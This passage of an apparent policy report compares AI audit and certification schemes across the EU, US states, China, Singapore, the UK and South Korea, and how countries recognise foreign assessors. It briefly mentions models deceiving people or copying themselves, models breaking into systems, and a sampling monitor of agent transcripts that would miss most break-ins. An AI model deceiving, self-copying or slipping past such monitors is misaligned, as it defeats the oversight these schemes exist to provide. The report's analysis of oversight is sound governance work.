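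Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that Team-NB, the European association of medical-device assessors, told the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Its members had been through a similar designation process under the EU's medical-device laws. They have a commercial interest in quick designation, but the EU accepted that the assessment arrangements were late when it postponed the rules.

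The late standards worsen the shortage of assessors by increasing demand for them. Until the Commission cites standards for the remaining requirements, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body once the rules apply, and manufacturers cannot use the exemption for products that follow harmonised standards.

The Omnibus makes it somewhat easier to increase the supply of assessment bodies. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application where the product law allows it. Bodies already designated under the product laws may also assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would expire about six months before the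 rules for regulated products begin to apply, so it would mainly help manufacturers who have their products assessed early.

### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to the general-purpose model that the Seoul company rents. Its developer does not need a declaration of conformity, a CE mark or a notified body. All providers of such models have documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

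There are no harmonised standards for these duties, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a comparable tool. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity. To show how they comply, developers can rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate, but a regulator does not have to presume that they comply.

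The code's safety and security chapter asks developers to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They don't need accreditation, and the developer chooses them.

A developer may skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call for applications, and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic because few organisations can do the work, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard. Good evaluators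 may also turn down a developer that offers poor access or demands a veto over publication.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself. Under Article 92, its AI Office may do so to judge compliance when a developer has supplied too little information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Developers that refuse access risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's permission to review the company's risk report.

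If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model, the AI Office usually supervises the system as well as the model. Suppose a frontier developer sells face-recognition software that must be assessed by a notified body. The Commission is responsible for the assessment but delegates it to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. If the body does the job badly, the Commission can withdraw it immediately. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but a body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission, so it has less reason to be lenient than the auditors whom Gujarat's factories used to hire.

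## Audit and certification schemes in the United States, China and other countries

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a frontier model. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements with developers, while China requires companies to pass a state review before they offer a chatbot to the public. Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea encourage outside checks but don't make most of them compulsory. These schemes differ in who does the assessment, which standards they use, whether it happens before release, whether a company can refuse, and the consequences of failing.

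### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later White House statements name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

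The accord has four layers. First, each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

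The accord gives the outside auditor a narrow task, which is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what is intended. Suppose its policy is that an automated monitor reads 5 per cent of its agents' transcripts and alerts staff to anything suspicious. If the monitor does this and staff follow up every alert, the auditor can give the company a clean report, even though the monitor would miss about 95 of every 100 isolated break-ins. METR's reviews of Anthropic were more useful because they examined whether the evidence and safeguards were good enough, but the accord does not require a company to have anyone assess that. A company can also choose almost anyone as its auditor because,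 as Desai objects, the accord does not define independence.

The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company committed only to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by that date.

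No date has been set for completing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, spend six months negotiating the scope and receive the report in 2028 without missing any of the deadlines. The auditor is also due to be in place a month before the minimum standards are. An experienced auditor could help improve the standards, but would then be auditing its own advice, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies to do. The White House has added to the confusion over the auditor's role by saying, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the internal team and the external auditor are both there "to monitor model safety". An auditor who helped run the monitoring could hardly give an independent opinion on whether it worked.

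The accord is voluntary and has no stated penalty for breaking it. A company that ignored it would risk its reputation and the president's displeasure, which could matter a good deal if it sells to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked over legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

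### Federal testing before release

The federal government also has a voluntary arrangement for examining models itself. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 established a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release.

Government testers may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no private auditor is allowed to know. But three months later the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders had little means of judging the tests. On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates objected to a confidential process and asked for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but it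 does not apply to the kinds of risk covered, the testers' qualifications or what happens after a bad result. Without that information, a buyer would learn very little from a developer's announcement that the government had examined its model.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

State laws have more force. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most strictly to large frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework's topics, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, include "using third parties" to assess those risks and the measures against them.

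This only requires a developer to describe its approach, so a developer could comply by explaining that it seldom uses third parties. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. An outside evaluation is not a condition of release.

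An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but legislators dropped it before the bill became law.

SB 53 can still make a voluntary audit binding. The text on Counsel Stack requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a developer writes that an outside laboratory will test every model for biological risk before release, then skips the test, it breaks the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company's promise under the White House accord would also become binding if the company copied it into its Californian framework. Developers therefore have a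 reason to keep their frameworks vague, and they can change them later if they publish the new version with a justification.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and does not require an outside audit. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

In Illinois, SB 315, also called AISMA, requires large frontier developers to undergo audits by independent third parties. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. According to DLA Piper (2026), auditors must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

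The guarantee of access improves on the White House accord. METR had access at Anthropic because the company allowed it, whereas an auditor in Illinois can cite the law when a developer withholds a document. But the developer's confidentiality rules could still keep the auditor's findings from the public, as happened with the redactions at Anthropic.

In July 2026 DLA Piper called AISMA the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. That is true for frontier developers, but employers in New York City may also have to get a bias audit of their hiring tools. The developer of the underlying model does not need any audit.

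Californian legislators have also considered audits of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that had each passed one house by early August. They would require the auditor to submit its report on child safety to the attorney general, so an operator could not conceal an unfavourable one.

### State-approved verification organisations

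Other proposals would have the state approve expert bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to assess AI companies. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted the idea in several states. Supporters hope that these bodies can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

California's first attempt, SB 813, stalled in 2025. It would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Legal protection is a strong incentive to seek certification, but it means an injured person could lose a claim because an assessor had been careless.

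The revised SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws give California its first two official roles in choosing AI auditors.

Legislators appear to have narrowed what the organisations check. An earlier version, analysed by the California State Assembly, allowed a covered audit to examine whether an AI system itself complied with state law, or to assess the system against an "advanced safety standard". The August text, available as GovBuddy's *SB 813*, covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can do that work with existing methods, but it reveals less about how a model behaves. The state's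 Government Operations Agency designates organisations that have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing ways to measure them. If the agency applies this test seriously, it could keep out firms that know how to review procedures but have never evaluated a model.

California now has a procedure for approving auditors, and Illinois requires audits. An auditor approved in California could carry out the audits required in Illinois if it also met that state's conditions, but neither state has to accept the other's judgment of which auditors are competent.

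Other legislatures have been more cautious. In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed SB 384 and HB 797, which only direct a state commission to evaluate the framework. Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia had become the first state to advance it through legislation. In Congress, the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper calls a discussion draft, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one, so under this plan too the developer would hire its own auditor, though it would have to be a licensed one.

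### China's security assessments

In China, AI products face outside scrutiny before the public can use them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other authorities issued in 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators interpret this criterion broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

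The provider first has the service assessed, either by its own staff or by an outside laboratory. State institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry, also test AI systems. The provider submits its documents to the provincial branch of the CAC, and the national office then reviews them. Officials can test the service themselves. The procedure is formally a registration, but it works much like a licence because a provider cannot lawfully offer such a service to the public without completing it. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 generative AI services. Products that only connect to a registered model go through a simpler local procedure.

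Chinese regulators have set numerical thresholds, which the European rules largely lack. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published the main technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025, follows the same approach. The "T" marks it as recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because officials refer to it when deciding on registration.

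TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including terrorism, pornography and incitement to overthrow the state. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's legal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The provider examines the training data and the service's answers, using tests such as these:

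| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | Bank of 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Bank of 500 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

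The last two tests complement each other well. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first of them and fail the second.

The 90 per cent threshold applies to all the questions together, so a service can pass even if it fails every question on one kind of discrimination. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each kind. If exactly 50 of the 2,000 concern age and the provider draws 1,000 at random, about 25 of those will concern age. A service that gives an ageist answer to all 25 but does well on everything else scores 97.5 per cent and passes. The emotion-recognition system described earlier also had good average results but poor ones for people over 70.

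These tests would also miss the bias that matters most in hiring, because a model can write well about equality and still rank women's CVs lower. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that don't offer generative AI to the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to the Seoul company anyway if it sold its system only to employers.

The Chinese and American schemes overlap more in the dangers they name than in the tests they require. China's TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. It sets detailed tests and thresholds for political content and discrimination, but none for these dangers.

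A provider that fails cannot register its service. If a provider breaks the rules after launch, the authorities can warn it, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also impose penalties under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. During inspections, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. No American law discussed here gives officials comparable access to an ordinary chatbot. The Chinese authorities also use this access for political censorship, so a foreign government that relied on a Chinese registration would partly be relying on a judgement about acceptable speech.

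China also has voluntary certification. In 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. Certification bodies need approval from the Certification and Accreditation Administration, the national certification authority. A company can show a management-system certificate to customers, but it must still register any service that falls under the Interim Measures. The certificate has more in common with its foreign equivalents than the registration does, because auditors in China and abroad work from the same international text.

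### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with free software. Government agencies introduced it in 2022, and a foundation has developed it as open source since 2023. It covers eleven principles, including fairness, robustness, accountability and human oversight. A company answers questions about its procedures, supplies documents as evidence and runs technical tests on its own computers, and the software produces a report.

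AI Verify's original tests suit the Seoul company quite well because they can measure differences between groups in a system that sorts people into categories. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so each buyer must decide whether the figures in the report are good enough. Its developers warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe.

AI Verify is voluntary, and companies can use it to test their own systems before or after release. Outsiders can repeat the technical tests more easily than they could if the software were secret, but they would still need access to the system and the data. A company that dislikes its results can keep the report private.

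Chatbots and other generative systems are harder to test because they can fail in many more ways. In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used such systems with 16 specialist testers. They tested complete applications, such as a chatbot with its instructions and sources of information, rather than the models alone.

The pilot mostly produced lessons about how to test. Participants had to work out which risks mattered for each use, and they seldom had suitable test data. Testers often needed to examine intermediate steps, such as which documents the application had retrieved, as well as the final answer. Using language models to grade answers required skill and checking by people. For those writing a common standard, these findings suggest that laboratories could agree on how to choose and document tests sooner than on a single set of questions. However,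 the organisations had volunteered, and the pilot did not measure whether testing reduced harm to users.

Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Participating companies get help and practical experience, but no government guarantee that their product is safe.

### The United Kingdom's assurance roadmap

The British government has concentrated on improving the work of those who assess AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identified weaknesses in the quality of assurance and in assessors' skills and access to information. To raise quality, it considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment methods, and accrediting firms.

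The government preferred to start with the assessors themselves. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then to work on the skills assessors need and the information clients should give them. This order makes sense if the methods are still changing, because accrediting a firm for a method that will be outdated in a year would achieve little. But it does not stop clients from choosing the most lenient assessor.

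The government also committed £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing and assessing AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The fund may eventually supply some of the missing methods, but it does not require anyone to use them. Under the roadmap, a British client decides whether and when to have an assessment done, and chooses the assessor and the criteria. Failing carries no penalty unless the problem breaches another law, such as the data protection rules that the ICO enforces.

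The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some frontier models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. Its staff have expertise that few private firms can match, but the institute has no general power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, would affect the Seoul company at home. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that make or inform important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. The company must first review whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion.

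If it does, the company has to manage the system's risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of what it has done. It also has to be able to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. Several duties in the EU's AI Act are similar, so companies could use much of the same paperwork for both laws. The Korean law doesn't require a declaration of conformity or a mark before sale.

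Certification is voluntary, but under Article 30 a company should "endeavour" to have high-impact AI verified and certified in advance. The ministry can support the private organisations that do this work, for example with guidelines, research and training. One of them, the Telecommunications Technology Association, already certifies the trustworthiness of AI products. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give certified products preference in their deliberations.

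That preference may matter more than the word "endeavour". If the Seoul company hopes to sell its system to a ministry or a public hospital, a certificate could help it win the contract, which would give competitors a reason to get one too.

South Korea's fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company cannot be fined merely for lacking a certificate. If a company neglected its duties for high-impact AI, the ministry could investigate, order it to correct the problem, and fine it if it ignored the order. An order to stop selling the system would harm the company far more than the fine. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

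The law sets separate duties for developers of very large models. A developer whose system was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry. California's threshold is of the same order, while the EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that level. Developers do the assessment themselves in all three places, although the European code of practice usually asks for external evaluators as well.

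### Where the requirements overlap

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most of them did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study looked for public evidence that arrangements existed, so it may miss confidential testing and give credit for rules that nobody enforces.

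The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, published the paper. Two of the paper's three leaders work in Beijing and the third at Cambridge. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as well as BSI and the French organisation SaferAI. They called for coordinated safety evaluations that yield comparable and reviewable evidence. Experts from rival countries can evidently agree that such evidence would be useful, although agreeing on the test is harder.

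The existing schemes overlap more in paperwork than in what they measure. An account of a company's controls would be useful under all five schemes in the table, and an auditor could collect much of it once for all of them. Test results are harder to reuse. China's thresholds concern what a chatbot writes, Singapore's original tests concern how a system treats groups of people, and California's reports concern catastrophes. Even excellent laboratory work for one of these could be unusable under the other two. The table omits the UK because its roadmap leaves the choice of evidence to assessors and their clients.

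| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | China's generative AI rules | Singapore's AI Verify | South Korea's high-impact AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | External auditor hired by the company | Developer; outsiders optional | Provider or laboratory, then the regulator | Company or a tester it chooses | Company; certifier optional |
| Timing | Training and use | Before release, with later updates | Before public launch | Any time | Throughout use; certification ideally before sale |
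| Compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except certification |
| Cost of failure | No set penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | No launch, or suspension | No set penalty | Correction order, then up to 30 million won |
| **Account of risk controls** | Yes | Yes, published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Test results** | Not specified | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Pass rates for answers and refusals | Fairness, robustness and explainability | Not specified |
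| **Training data** | Not specified | Not specified | Sources and sampled content | Data-governance records | Outline, where feasible |
| **Human oversight** | Not specified | Not specified | Staff who monitor the service | Yes | Yes |

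## How one country comes to accept another's certificates

If the maker of the CV-screening system wants to sell in five countries, one auditor could collect much of the paperwork for all of them, but none of the five governments would have to accept the auditor's findings. States and industries have developed four ways of relying on checks made abroad. The table ranks them by how much control the importing country, here Germany, gives up.

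| Mechanism | What Germany would accept | What the Seoul company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Nothing, since a map only shows where two sets of requirements overlap | It could reuse its documents |
| Recognition among accreditation bodies | That a Korean certification body is competent, if a law or contract refers to the arrangement | A buyer in Munich might trust its Korean certificate |
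| Treaty on assessors | A Korean assessor's finding that a product meets European rules | A laboratory in Seoul could carry out a European assessment |
| Equivalence | Korean rules in place of European ones | It would only have to follow Korean law |

### Mapping one framework onto another

A mapping, often called a crosswalk, sets the requirements of one framework beside the matching parts of another. In October 2023 Singapore's government and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Japan and NIST later did the same for Japan's AI guidelines for business. The Seoul company can use such a table to see which of the documents it wrote for one country it can reuse to answer questions from another.

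Mappings cost little to produce, and even rival governments can write them, because neither has to trust the other. However, the requirements they match may not be equally strict. One framework might require a written policy on human oversight, while another requires recruiters to catch 45 of 50 planted errors. A company whose recruiters pass that test can probably also produce a policy, but having a policy is no evidence that they would pass. A good mapping therefore shows which framework's evidence can be reused for the other. Someone also has to revise it whenever either framework changes.

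### How accreditation bodies check one another

The employer in Munich may have no idea how strict Korea's accreditation body is. Accreditation bodies deal with this problem by evaluating one another. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, or APAC, sends trained evaluators to re-examine each signatory of its recognition arrangement at least every four years. Signatories must treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own, and encourage users in their own economies to accept the results. The evaluators could be lenient because their own organisations will be evaluated in turn, but they also have a reason to be strict, since one careless member reduces the value of every member's accreditation.

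Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) links the regional groups into a worldwide arrangement. On 1 January 2026 it replaced two older organisations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026), from the British accreditation body UKAS, puts the number of countries represented at 142. According to *Global ACI Recognition*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, it had 126 full members in January 2026. The regional groups themselves undergo peer evaluation every four years.

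Politics has not prevented this kind of cooperation. China's national accreditation body has long taken part in the arrangements that Global ACI inherited. In 2025, a year after Turkey suspended trade with Israel, Europe's accreditation bodies chose one candidate from Turkey's accreditation body and one from Israel's to lead their working group on AI, according to European Accreditation's *Resolutions of the 59th EA General Assembly* (2025). It helps that members only have to agree on whether an assessor is competent, and can leave their governments to decide what AI should be allowed to do.

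Buyers may confuse the old IAF with the International Forum for Accreditation (IFA), which runs its own recognition arrangement for accreditation bodies. The IFA is neither the successor to the IAF nor part of Global ACI. If a contract requires accreditation under Global ACI's arrangement, accreditation from a body that belongs only to the IFA does not qualify.

### Does the arrangement cover AI management systems?

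Accreditation bodies join the arrangement for one kind of work at a time. Global ACI's *Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026) dates the Czech Accreditation Institute's recognition to 1999 for certifying management systems, but only to 2018 for validation and verification. Recognition for management systems is further divided by subject. IAF's *Annex 1* arranges the standards in five levels. The table shows the standards at each level for information security and those that would take the same positions for AI.

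| Level | What it concerns | Information security | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | The activity | Management-system certification | Management-system certification |
| 3 | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| 4 | Extra rules for that subject | ISO/IEC 27006 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 5 | The certified company | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |

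At the end of 2024, IAF's list included the information-security standards at levels 4 and 5 but no AI standards. ISO and IEC had not yet published ISO/IEC 42006. In October 2025 the members of the new organisation, Global ACI, decided to carry over the schemes that IAF listed at the end of 2025, according to its *Approved Resolutions* (2025).

Regional groups have acted sooner. In November 2025 European accreditation bodies made ISO/IEC 42006 compulsory at level 4 for accrediting certifiers of AI management systems. APAC now includes AI management systems in its regional arrangement. Recognition remains patchy. The American accreditation body, ANAB, accredits certifiers for the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but its list, *International Recognition*, includes ISO/IEC 27001 and not ISO/IEC 42001. A certification body can therefore hold an accreditation for AI that its accreditor's international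 recognition does not cover.

This may help explain why some certifiers hold several accreditations. In March, BSI (2026) announced that it had become the first body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body. If customers everywhere accepted one accreditation, the other two would be of little use.

National programmes also differ in age. Singapore began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the British pilot has finished and that applications now go through the normal procedure. Canada accredited its first certifier using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then moved to the published version.

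The Canadian pilot also showed a limit of recognition. ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, and IAF (2025) reported that in higher-risk uses it should be paired with sector-specific schemes, which add testable criteria and sampling rules. Otherwise auditors' interpretations diverge. Two competent, accredited auditors might disagree about how many bias tests the Seoul company should have run.

A sector scheme for hiring software could eventually join the worldwide arrangement too. If the scheme is privately owned, its owner would first have to become a stakeholder member of Global ACI and then have the scheme evaluated. Food-safety schemes have taken a similar route.

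### Why a regulator may still refuse a certificate

The German accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), explains that results gain mutual recognition only if a government refers to the Global ACI arrangement in law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in a contract. The arrangement's members are accreditation bodies, which cannot make promises on behalf of regulators. Slogans popular with accreditation bodies, such as European Accreditation's "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", leave out these conditions.

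A regulator can therefore accept that a Korean certification body is excellent and still refuse its certificate. The law may require an assessor that the regulator itself has designated, as the EU's AI Act does for notified bodies. Or the certificate may cover only how the Seoul company is managed, while the regulator wants to know whether the system ranks women fairly.

Global ACI wants more governments to write its arrangement into their rules. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators that the Australian accreditation body NATA has made available, offers a model clause. The clause specifies certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". That wording is important because there are gaps in recognition for AI. An employer could put the same clause in its contract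 with the Seoul company.

Germany's entry into Global ACI shows how carefully states protect their authority. In September 2025 European Accreditation agreed to apply for membership, but its members wanted Global ACI's constitution changed so that nobody would have to follow requirements that broke national or regional law. According to European Accreditation's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026), the revised text gave national law precedence and barred Global ACI from competing in the market. DAkkS had sent only a letter of intent, and the German economics ministry had the final decision. In September 2026 Global ACI (2026) announced that DAkkS had joined as a full member. European bodies insisted on this much protection for a technical arrangement about assessors' competence, so they are unlikely to accept foreign judgements about rights more easily.

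### What recognition would save

Suppose five markets each charge €40,000 for a full assessment of the CV-screening system. Without recognition, the company pays €200,000. If 70 per cent of the requirements are common to all five markets and each accepts the first assessor's findings on them, the company pays €28,000 once for the common part and €12,000 in each market for the rest, or €88,000 in total. If only 20 per cent of the requirements are common and recognised, it pays €8,000 once and €32,000 in each market, or €168,000 in total.

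These figures assume that every requirement costs the same to check and that recognition itself is free. The saving shrinks quickly if either assumption is wrong.

| Change to the 70 per cent example | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No change | €88,000 |
| The other four markets each charge €3,000 to review the foreign report | €100,000 |
| One of the five markets refuses all foreign results | €116,000 |
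| The common requirements account for only 30 per cent of the cost | €152,000 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for AI today. Governments ask for similar accounts of a company's controls, which are fairly cheap to check, but they require different tests, which can be expensive. Governments could therefore truthfully announce that 70 per cent of requirements are aligned while companies save less than a quarter of their costs.

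Recognition also removes some protection. If each assessor has a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious fault, the chance that five working independently all miss it is about 1 per cent. That chance rises to 40 per cent if four markets rely on the fifth market's assessor. The real difference would be smaller, because assessors who use similar methods tend to miss the same faults. Still, the PIP implants reached 68 countries, and a mistake by a widely recognised AI assessor could spread as far. Part of the money saved through recognition would be well spent on unannounced repeat checks.

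### Article 39 of the EU's AI Act

Unlike an arrangement among accreditation bodies, a treaty can oblige a regulator to accept foreign assessors. Under the AI Act's *Article 39* (European Commission), assessors established in another country may do the work of notified bodies if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. They must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

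The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but impose no duties of their own, give stronger encouragement. *Recital 127* calls on the European Commission to "actively explore" international instruments for this purpose and, in particular, to pursue mutual recognition agreements. It presents this as following from the EU's commitments under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

No agreement under Article 39 appears to exist yet. The EU has recognition agreements with several countries, but they cover goods such as radio equipment and machinery. Adding AI now would be hard, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 and European committees have not finished most of the standards that a foreign laboratory would have to apply.

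An agreement would change who may assess a product, but not the requirements it must meet. A laboratory in Seoul would examine face-recognition software against European law, and the company would still need a separate check for any market with different rules. The agreement would make no difference for the CV-screening system, since the AI Act lets the provider assess the system itself. Makers of biometric systems, medical devices and other products that need a notified body would be most likely to benefit.

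Even without a treaty, some of the certification work can take place abroad. A European notified body may subcontract tests to a laboratory in Seoul if the provider agrees, but the notified body remains responsible for the result. The provider still has to hire the notified body, which will probably want to check the laboratory's work.

The EU's partners may also have little to offer in return. A recognition treaty is attractive if exporters on both sides face compulsory assessments. South Korea does not require outside certification of high-impact AI, so EU exporters do not need a treaty to make Korea accept their assessors. Korean exporters of biometric systems have much to gain from one, so Korea would have to offer the EU something else, perhaps in another sector.

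### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) is the best test of how such treaties work because it applied one general framework to six very different sectors. Its annexes covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational craft, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Its preamble required foreign checks to offer assurance equivalent to each side's own procedures.

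The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked. An American authority could designate an American laboratory to assess equipment against European rules, and a joint committee then added the laboratory to a list that both sides accepted. The US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that the committee first had to amend the annexes and their transitional arrangements. *Decision 4/2001 of the Joint Committee* (2001), published in the Official Journal, records that the committee was still adding assessors under both annexes in May 2001.

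These were favourable subjects because laboratories on either side of the Atlantic could measure a device's radio emissions with the same kind of instrument. The US telecommunications regulator was also beginning to let private bodies certify equipment, so accepting foreign private bodies was less of a change. Other governments chose telecommunications for early agreements too. APEC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* (1998) let each Asia-Pacific economy decide whether to take part. An economy could begin by accepting foreign test reports and accept foreign certificates later.

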